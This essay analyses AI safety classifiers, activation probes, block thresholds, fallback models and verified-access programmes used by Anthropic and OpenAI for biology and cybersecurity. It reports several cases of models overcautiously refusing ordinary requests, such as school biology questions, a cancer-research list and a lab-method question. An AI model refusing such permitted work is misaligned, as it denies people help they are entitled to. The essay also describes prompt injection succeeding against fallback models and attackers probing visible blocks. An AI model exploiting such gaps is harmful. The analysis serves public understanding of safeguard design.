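Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker has much less control over a model's internal activations than over its words. The 7,000 exchanges are weak evidence for this, since the people who wrote them were not trying to beat a probe. Red-teaming is better evidence, and testers found only one serious bypass of the finished system, which used the probe as its first line of defence.

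A probe works only on the model it was trained on, because activations differ between models, so the developer must train a new probe for each release. A classifier that reads text can, in principle, be reused across models.

### How the scores combine

In the finished 2026 system, which Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both:

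final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, a fairly strong sign of harm, and the classifier gives −3, a fairly strong sign that the reply is harmless. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about a 44% chance of harm. If the classifier had given −1, the final score would have been 0.65, or about 66%. In both cases the final score lies between the two original scores, and the developer's threshold determines whether the system blocks the reply.

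The probe still contributes to the decision when the larger classifier runs, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the red-team exchanges by suspiciousness, and the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the rankings of two text-reading classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining two text-reading classifiers brought only a modest gain.

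The researchers chose the weights that performed best on the same data they used to report the result, so the result is slightly inflated. The choice made little difference for this pair, because equal weights did almost as well.

The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula now gives 0 + (0.055 × 1) = 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. That cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and 5.4 × 8 is 43, which is where the paper's claim of a 40-fold reduction comes from. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older pair of input and output classifiers, which used less compute than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

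The table compares the four designs as Cunningham and colleagues measured them. It sets the cost of the older pair at 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The finished system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic measured this in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. It reports an 87% fall from the 0.38% figure from 2025. However, the older design refused only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it with newer thresholds, which suggests a smaller improvement of about a third. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two designs that came between them, but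 it needed much less compute.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any harmful ones the system correctly refused.

These rates are low partly because few people ask about weapons. A classifier that blocked most of biology would have to escalate and refuse far more. If it escalated 20% of traffic, the formula would put its compute use at 0.20, nearly four times that of the weapons filter but less than half that of the earlier cascade. With a probe as the first stage, computing power is no longer a strong reason to keep a block narrow. The main harm from a wide block is to the people whose work it refuses.

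### Why a classifier trained on one domain ignores another

When a classifier is trained on a constitution about weapons, every harmful example in its training data comes from a category the constitution forbids. Everything else is either labelled harmless or absent, so the classifier does not learn a general concept of danger.

A request for help breaking into a company's network contains no chemistry or biology, and it probably resembles the ordinary programming questions in the harmless pool more than anything on the forbidden list. Training has also penalised the classifier heavily for giving harmless text a high score. A low score is therefore correct under the rules it learned, even though any person would recognise the request as criminal.

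Wording a request like a jailbreak would not necessarily change the classifier's decision. Sharma and colleagues rewrote both harmful and harmless training examples, so a suspicious style alone did not reliably indicate harm, and the classifier learned to classify requests by their content.

In practice, a classifier may flag a harmless question because it shares vocabulary with the forbidden list, as Fable 5's did with the caterpillar question. It may catch a harmful request just outside its rules for the same reason, but developers can't rely on this, because its response to such requests depends on how closely they happen to resemble its training examples.

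To cover a neighbouring domain, a developer has to write rules and generate examples for it, either as additions to an existing constitution or for a new classifier. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for biology, cybersecurity and distillation. Extra probes would add very little compute, because they could all use the same activations. But each new classifier has its own false positives, and any of them can affect a user.

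### How OpenAI and Google monitor biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's most capable public model. OpenAI uses the same design for cybersecurity as for biology and chemistry, which it treats as one area. It checks all conversations in two stages.

In the first stage, fast classifiers check whether the content is about either area. Some read the model's activations, and others are updated versions of the classifiers OpenAI used for earlier models. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second stage. There, a language model that OpenAI has trained to reason about safety decides which category in a written list of threats the reply belongs to, if any, and blocks replies in the high-risk categories. These categories include some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

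For uses it considers higher-risk, OpenAI also runs classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it writes, checking for patterns that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. If they find one, the system pauses the reply while the reasoning model checks it, then either continues or ends the reply. A user with a harmless question may notice a short delay instead of losing the answer. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model.

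| | Anthropic's 2026 system | OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First stage checks for | Harmful content | Any content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity |
| First stage consists of | One probe | Several classifiers, any of which can escalate |
| Second stage consists of | A fine-tuned classifier | A reasoning model |
| Decision rests on | A weighted sum of two scores | A category in a list of threats |

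Because OpenAI's first stage screens requests by subject, it should escalate nearly everything a working biologist asks. That uses more computing power, but a more capable model then examines each of those requests. The first stage can miss a harmful request that does not look like biology, such as a question about buying equipment. Anthropic's first stage could catch that request only if its training data included similar ones.

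OpenAI's second stage has to produce a category as well as a verdict, which should help the company later review why the system blocked something. A reasoning model is likely to be slower and more expensive per exchange than a classifier that gives a single score. The system card has no cost comparison like Anthropic's, so it's hard to say how much more expensive.

OpenAI also tries to make its layers fail independently. It trains the model to refuse biological misuse and trains the classifiers separately, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. For the same reason, Anthropic pairs a probe with a classifier that reads text.

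OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards to the user. Vetted life-science organisations can get some dual-use help that the monitors would otherwise block, though monitoring continues and the highest-risk categories stay blocked. For accounts it has flagged as potentially high-risk, OpenAI can set the model itself to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests.

Google (2026) gives a more general account in its update on responsible AI, which describes two layers of protection. One is training, which shapes how the model responds. The other lies outside the model and includes safety filters and "conditional system instructions", which are presumably extra instructions that the system gives the model in certain situations. Such instructions would steer the model's answer rather than block it.

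Google's framework groups biological risks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and treats cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation as separate areas, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an older model. OpenAI's monitors cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The work on probes for Gemini shows that researchers are adapting the same low-compute technique to Google's models, but it does not establish that any particular Google product uses a probe to guard against biological risks.

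## Choosing how wide to block

A trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold, which is the score at which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more innocent ones, and raising it lets more of both through.

Suppose four users send requests to a model with a biology classifier, which scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). A pupil's question about cells scores 0.02, a nurse's question about a poisoned patient 0.20, a weapons programme's carefully disguised request 0.55, and a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the system blocks the weapons programme's request and the vaccine researcher's. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.65 to help the researcher, the weapons programme gets an answer too. If the developer lowers it to 0.1 to be safer,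 the system also blocks the nurse's question.

### The safety margin

In August 2026, Anthropic published a diagram of its biology block, with content running from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary. At Fable 5's launch the boundary was far to the left, which made the safety margin very wide. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a lightly disguised harmful request may still fall inside it.

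A developer can reduce the number of blocks in three ways. Raising the threshold for blocking gives up some protection. Training a better classifier takes work, but it can then tell legitimate requests from harmful ones more often, so the developer can shrink the safety margin without letting more harm through. Changing the rules so that a task is no longer in scope also reduces blocks, without making the classifier more accurate. Companies often announce only the total reduction, so readers have to work out how much came from each change.

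### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model handles one million sessions, and 100 of them are malicious. The table compares two classifiers that each catch 99 of the malicious sessions and differ only in how many harmless sessions they block.

| | Blocks 5% of harmless sessions | Blocks 0.05% of harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions blocked | 99 | 99 |
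| Harmless sessions blocked | About 50,000 | About 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.2% | 17% |

The share of correct blocks is the number of malicious sessions blocked divided by all blocked sessions. For the left-hand column, that is 99 ÷ (99 + 49,995), or 0.2%. If each session belongs to a different person, the system blocks about 50,000 innocent people to catch 99 malicious ones. The more precise classifier blocks about 500 innocent people, and roughly five in six of its blocks are still mistakes.

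The result follows from how rare malicious sessions are. There are 9,999 harmless sessions for every malicious one, so even a classifier that wrongly blocks only one harmless session in 20 will block mostly harmless sessions. A block is therefore very weak evidence against a user, and a developer who banned everyone the broad classifier stopped would be wrong about 499 times in 500.

Both classifiers in the table catch 99 malicious sessions, but the right-hand one is better because it makes fewer wrongful blocks. A developer who only raised the threshold on the left-hand classifier would lose some of those catches. Suppose the higher threshold cut wrongful blocks to 500 but caught only 90 malicious sessions. The original, lower threshold would then stop nine more malicious sessions but make about 49,500 more wrongful blocks, or 5,500 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends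 on how much worse a miss is than a wrongful block.

A simple rule expresses the comparison:

block when p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that a request is harmful, H is the expected harm from answering a harmful one, and C is the harm from blocking a harmless one. When p is small, the rule is to block if p is greater than about C ÷ H. If answering a harmful request does a thousand times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful.

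If a miss is a million times worse than a wrongful block, the rule requires the developer to block every session it knows nothing about, even though only one in 10,000 sessions in the example is malicious. The possibility of a catastrophe therefore can't settle how wide a block should be, because the same argument would justify withholding the whole model. H has to reflect how likely an answer is to lead to a disaster and how much the attacker could have learned elsewhere. C falls if the blocked user still gets a decent answer from a fallback model.

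### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they were stricter than ideal. They affected under 5% of sessions on average, which is close to the left-hand column of the example. But that share includes any malicious sessions the classifiers caught, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

After the model returned from its suspension in July 2026, users complained about how it handled questions taught in schools, such as those about caterpillars and mitochondria. The physician Derya Unutmaz also posted a screenshot in which Fable 5 appeared to refuse to list ten unanswered questions in cancer research, according to NDTV Profit. He called the model "as useless as before", and other users threatened to cancel their subscriptions. In a notice, Anthropic told users that the safeguards were "intentionally broad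 right now" so that it could offer Mythos-level abilities sooner, and that they might flag safe, routine work.

In the mitochondria case, the user received a basic answer, presumably from the fallback model, along with the notice. The screenshots come from annoyed users, so they can't be used to estimate how often such blocks happened. But they match Anthropic's stated intention, since a block on almost all biology will also stop school biology.

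The security researchers who complained in June had run into similar blocks. Wrongful blocks in cybersecurity can affect programmers who don't think of themselves as security specialists, because almost every programmer has to fix flaws and handle passwords.

### The August 2026 revision

Anthropic announced a narrower biology block on 7 August 2026, two months after launch. To narrow the block, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

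The new version lets through everyday health and classroom questions but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones, and in its diagram the boundary moves further to the right.

Anthropic's August post reported an 85% drop in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied the figure only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The revision kept the block on professional research, so a virologist would have noticed little difference either way. If the August wording is right, most of what the launch version blocked was therefore elementary. The total may have fallen by less than 85% if the September wording is right.

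The August post also gives no figure for the harmful requests that the new version misses. Anthropic reports only having verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much, if any, came from accepting more misses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, framed the choice as "access versus catastrophe". That framing fits the choice of threshold, but better training can improve access without making catastrophe more likely.

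To find out which blocks are mistakes, a developer needs to look at real traffic. Partly for this reason, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Some business customers disliked this enough that the company later devised an alternative. People therefore have to give up some privacy, as well as wait, to get a more precise classifier.

### Changes since August

Anthropic has continued to adjust its blocks, and not always in the direction of fewer.

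| Date | Model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool; biology safeguards the same as Fable 5's |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | A wider biology block than on Opus 5 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

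The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 combines different kinds of change, including a rule change that allowed users to search source code for flaws. According to Anthropic's system card, the company also chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The number of wrongful blocks therefore fell even though the company had become more cautious about borderline requests.

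Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in early testing across Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. Blocks fell by 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, which implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, if other subjects added little (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). The biology blocks have drawn the most ridicule, but programmers seem to run into blocks far more often, probably because so many of the model's users write code.

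If the successive reductions were comparable, biology blocks would have fallen to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.60) and cybersecurity blocks to about 16% (0.40 × 0.40). These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured each change on a different model and mix of products. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

Anthropic's benchmarks show that blocks can also affect work outside the dangerous fields. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. When the classifiers intervened on Fable 5.1, a weaker Opus model finished the task, which Anthropic says probably lowered the score. Some of the gap may be chance, because scores vary between runs. If most of it is real, the safeguards deprive ordinary programmers of just over a quarter of the 18.9-point improvement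 from Fable 5, which scored 42.0%, to Mythos 5.1.

The width of a cybersecurity block now also depends on who is asking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multi-stage simulated cyber operations. The classifiers stopped all 50 at the first prompt for an unverified user. At the level meant for authorised penetration testers, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The strict setting therefore withheld a real ability from attackers, but it would have withheld it from unverified defenders too.

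### One laboratory question

Opus 5.5's wider biology block drew criticism within days of the model's release. For bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and four open-weight models, whose weights are public so that anyone can run them, to research and write a report on why a laboratory method works. The method uses a soap-like substance to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that a laboratory can find any microbial DNA in it. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers.

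Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models all answered.

| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | No such setting |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |

The "effort" setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At the same setting, Opus 5 tied for the best grade, and the open models scored higher than Opus 5 only when they reasoned for longer. The open models also cost less. DeepSeek's answers cost four or five cents each, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

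This test used one question and one grader, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses such questions or how the models compare in biology generally. But a determined person could have had a good answer from several other models within half an hour, so in this case the refusal withheld nothing from them. An ordinary Claude user might not have met a plain refusal either. Opus 5.5 passes blocked requests to Opus 5 by default, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026), although users can switch this off.

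Constantinides also complains that the safeguards are erratic. He says that Opus once refused to discuss the structure of DNA, or to explain a basic term in sequence analysis, in the same week that it freely answered questions about the genomes of dangerous viruses. If so, the classifier was both blocking harmless requests and allowing risky ones, and neither a higher nor a lower threshold would have fixed both errors. He dates the worst of this to before Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic described its biology filter as narrow, so a filter described that way can evidently still block many harmless requests.

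### The case for a broad block

Anthropic defends its biology block by comparing the harm from blocking too much with the harm from blocking too little. A biologist whose question goes to a weaker model loses some time or quality, and the company can correct the mistake in the next version, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. Anthropic says its launch restrictions deliberately accept many false positives in the short term to reduce the risk of an outcome that "could potentially be catastrophic".

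To make that more than a remote possibility, the company has to show that dangerous users exist and that the model would help them. It cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The evidence of the model's ability has become stronger since Fable 5's launch. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, and nearly half of the designs worked when two outside organisations tested them in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. A team with laboratory access could use that skill to develop a drug or a toxin.

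Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarises five biological cases from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. In one, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the researcher off its more capable models, so the help came from weaker ones, was mostly with data analysis and study design, and gave only limited uplift. A broad block is supposed to work this way, limiting the researcher to weaker models without cutting off all access to AI.

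Another case supports Anthropic's argument less well. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Fable 5 did not yet exist, so the classifier that caught the request predated the broad block. The platform that sent the request also automatically passed anything Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. A block on one company's model may do little if the attacker has another model ready, unless the first model is much more capable.

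### The case against

Critics argue that a broad block delays medicine and public health, and that a company is in no position to decide which research is too dangerous. Anthropic says its protein designers worked around ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5. If that is typical, every laboratory without access to the unblocked model does this work much more slowly than it could, and patients may wait longer for treatment. Under the rule, better models raise both C and H, so a more capable model does not automatically justify a wider block.

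The harm from a wrongful block can also rise suddenly. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Hantavirus infections can be fatal, and a delay may matter much more to people trying to contain a disease than to a student.

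The report should not count against Fable 5 in particular. *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) describes an outbreak on a cruise ship in early May, a month before Fable 5's release. If this is the same outbreak, the CDC researchers were probably using an earlier Claude model with a narrower filter. An anonymous online complaint from that month, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, fits this explanation. Its poster, pell, described asking Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine and getting a notice that its safety filters had paused the chat. One such post is weak evidence, but if narrower filters were already getting in the way of outbreak work, the block on almost all biology that followed in June would have been worse for the same researchers.

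OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, Digital Trends reports, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them. But in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company says its approach centres on prevention and that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. Its monitors also block some dual-use help, as in the design for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much ordinary research to give up for a margin of safety. Both have commercial reasons for their positions, since refusals drive away customers and a disaster would be ruinous.

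Scientists disagree about whether some of the blocks are mistakes. Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, collects reactions to the five cases. The evolutionary biologist Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research". Another concern, from the journal *Science*, is that companies such as Anthropic can judge a line of research dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of risky virology, is unsympathetic. He points out that the people in all five cases tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards, which conscientious researchers don't usually do. He also doubts that academics would decide any better, given the experiments they have defended.

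This ethical dispute also affects how false positives are counted. The worked example assumes we know which 100 sessions are malicious. The bird flu case is less clear. Anthropic itself calls the research clearly dual-use, and the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says that linking research to a weapons programme requires much more context, such as a scientist's publications, employer and funding. If experts with the full case file can't agree on whether a request was harmful, a developer's false-positive rate partly reflects its own view of what counts as harm. For example, many virologists would count blocked virology as an error, though Anthropic counts it as the classifier working correctly.

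The retired virologist Marc Eloit takes a middle position. He said that, from what he had seen of Anthropic's examples, the people involved could have managed without AI. But he added that AI makes such methods available to more people, and that the risk of discovering entirely new ways to make a virus more harmful is "very real". If he is right, the past cases are poor evidence for a broad block, and the argument for one depends on what the next models can do.

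Better figures would make some of this disagreement easier to settle. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has advised developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The company also wrote that in biology and cybersecurity "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". At each revision of its biology block, it has published the percentage fall in rejections of harmless requests. Until it also publishes how often the model complies with harmful ones, a biologist can see that the block rejects harmless requests less often but can't tell whether it has become less safe.

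## What the user gets after a block

A developer that blocks a domain must also decide what the blocked user gets. The simplest option is a refusal, which gives the user nothing. The system can instead pause and let the user reword the request or take it to another model, or it can send the request to a fallback model. The developer can also verify users' identities and lift the block for those it trusts. Anthropic does all of these, and which one a user gets depends on the subject, the product and the user's settings.

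### Fallback on Fable 5 and 5.1

In Claude's apps, fallback is on by default. When a classifier stops a request, the system reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The table shows what happens on Fable 5.1.

| Blocked subject | What answers instead | Charge for a block before any output |
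|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Development of advanced language models | An Opus model | Yes |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | No recommended fallback | Yes |

Blocked cybersecurity requests go to the older model, Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers. According to Anthropic, those classifiers pass requests for exploits and penetration tests on to Opus 4.8, so sending them to Opus 5 first would only add a step. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, which block some of these requests a second time.

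After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The classifiers may then block it again, because they read the whole conversation, including the original request. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

When Claude blocks a request sent through its API, the interface programmers use to build it into their own software, the default result is a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, labelled with the category that triggered it. Software that checks only for errors will miss it, so a company may not notice that its product has stopped answering some customers. Programmers can turn on fallback, which sends the request to another model, and either choose that model themselves or let Anthropic choose it.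 For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted choices.

Once an API conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, later requests in it usually go straight to that model for about an hour. This saves customers from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. It also means that a programmer whose first question is wrongly blocked may get the weaker model's answers to every harmless question that follows.

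### Charging for blocked requests

When blocks are visible, attackers can see whether an attempt worked, so they can send many versions of a request and learn from the ones that get through. Until at least August 2026, they could do this cheaply, because Anthropic had promised developers in *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that they would not pay for a request refused before the model had written anything. By September, Anthropic had begun charging for such refusals in three of the four subjects in the table, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the subjects where it measures the fewest false positives, which implies that wrongful blocks are more common in cybersecurity, the fourth subject.

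The charge for refused requests is too small to stop a determined group. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation used 412 tokens, so it would cost about 0.4 cents, and 10,000 attempts of that length would cost about $41. If each attempt included long documents and used 100,000 tokens, 10,000 attempts would cost about $10,000, or less if the attacker reused stored text at a discount. Refused requests also count towards the limit on how much a customer can send, which slows down automated probing.

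When the classifier blocks a virologist's legitimate question and Opus answers it instead, the virologist pays for both the refused request and the answer, although Anthropic refunds the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model. Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as false positives, so a low false-positive rate in biology doesn't mean that few biologists pay for refusals.

### The hidden limits on AI development

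Anthropic could have avoided helping attackers in this way by hiding the block, as it first did with its limits on AI development. According to the original system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, those limits might work by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

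After an angry reaction, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower and make fewer mistakes, which had let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

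There was a real reason to hide the limits, and thezvi accepts it. If users can see every block, they can work out which words to avoid, and the developer then has to block more widely. He also points out that every AI company's training already suppresses some answers in ways users can't see.

But he thinks Anthropic should have known better than to do it, because far more people would worry about hidden limits than would ever be affected by them. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage. He thinks a visible switch to Opus 4.8 would be less disruptive, even if it affected ten times as many requests and organisations, because users would still get an answer and would know which model it came from.

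Hidden limits also make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic relies partly on users' reports to find wrongful blocks, and users can't report a block they don't know about. An engineer might also spend days building on work that the system had made worse by design. Willison, another blogger, welcomed the reversal but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely, which Anthropic did not do.

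### How much protection the fallback leaves

An attacker whose request falls back still gets the weaker model's help, so a block is worth only the gap between the two models:

protection from the block = uplift from the strong model − uplift from the best available alternative

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a group has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous project with ordinary tools, a 3% chance with Opus and a 7% chance with the unblocked strong model. Blocking the strong model and sending the group's requests to Opus instead cuts its chance from 7% to 3%. Refusing outright wouldn't cut it further, because the group can open Opus and ask the same question there. As thezvi says of Fable's restrictions, "The alternative is Opus." Passing blocked requests to the weaker model therefore adds very little risk, as long as the developer sells that model to everyone.

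If a rival company's public model gives the group a 5% chance, the block lowers that chance by only two percentage points, whatever fallback the developer uses. The block also protects less each time the developer releases a better general model. In the example, a new Opus that raised the group's chance to 5% would halve the block's effect.

Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of cybersecurity skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its requests kept falling back. This is good evidence that the block removes most of the extra ability when the classifiers recognise the task. It is weaker evidence about attackers who disguise their requests, since these tests measured skill at the tasks.

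The gap persisted in the next generation, with Anthropic saying that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it reported. Mythos's lead over the best Opus model is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Blocking exploits therefore probably protects more than blocking searches for flaws would, which fits Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code.

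### When the fallback is easier to attack

Fallback can also expose legitimate users to prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads for the user. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports results from the Fable 5.1 system card, for which Anthropic ran such attacks with its normal safeguards on.

In a programming test by the security company Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. Against a stronger attacker, 64% of requests went to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from that group, and none came from Fable's own 2,826 answers. In a test where the model operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model.

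Part of the difference arises because the classifiers send the requests that look most dangerous to the fallback models. Those models therefore faced harder cases, and nobody knows how Fable would have handled them. But Anthropic found that this did not explain the whole difference. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Developers usually choose a fallback because it lacks dangerous skills, and these results suggest they should also check how well it resists attack.

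### Verified access

A weaker model may not be enough for people with a good reason to do blocked work. The vetted partners who got Mythos 5 at launch were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They got it through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software that Anthropic ran with the US government.

The Cyber Verification Program originally offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic divided it into three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

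| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers specialise in attack | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Testing those systems, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

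Applicants have to prove more at each higher tier. Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days. Penetration testing firms applying for Red Team Access need independent evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and gives no target time for a decision.

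Identity checks can't show what someone intends to do, so the programme also limits what a dishonest or hacked member could do. By default, members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems, and they need separate approval to serve clients. For the upper tiers, organisations must confirm that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and use phishing-resistant logins. Because organisations largely vouch for these controls themselves, this part of the check is weaker than the proof of identity. Anthropic also requires data retention by default so it can monitor for misuse.

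Legitimate defenders may still be refused access. Anthropic says it considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved members may also find permitted work blocked. In September, before the new tiers, a commenter cited by paddo said that Fable was still unusable for writing intrusion-detection rules, even inside the programme. This is one person's complaint, but Anthropic also warns members to expect some wrongful blocks.

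Approval in cybersecurity does not unlock biology. Biologists need the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government and which covers an organisation's own research and development. In early September the programme had just enrolled its first participants, and paddo reports that only US organisations could join. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes as recently expanded. Anthropic has published much less about which biology tasks approval unlocks. It describes the life sciences programme as open to organisations, so an independent biologist may have no equivalent of Defense Access.

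Customers can also benefit from the stronger model without being able to instruct it. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, scans a company's code for flaws and reports what it finds. It is available to Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme. This arrangement gives defenders much of the benefit and attackers little they can use, but it suits only tasks that a developer can turn into a fixed product.

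Verified access also means a less restricted version of the model has to exist. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are making this a priority.

### What fallbacks did to independent testing

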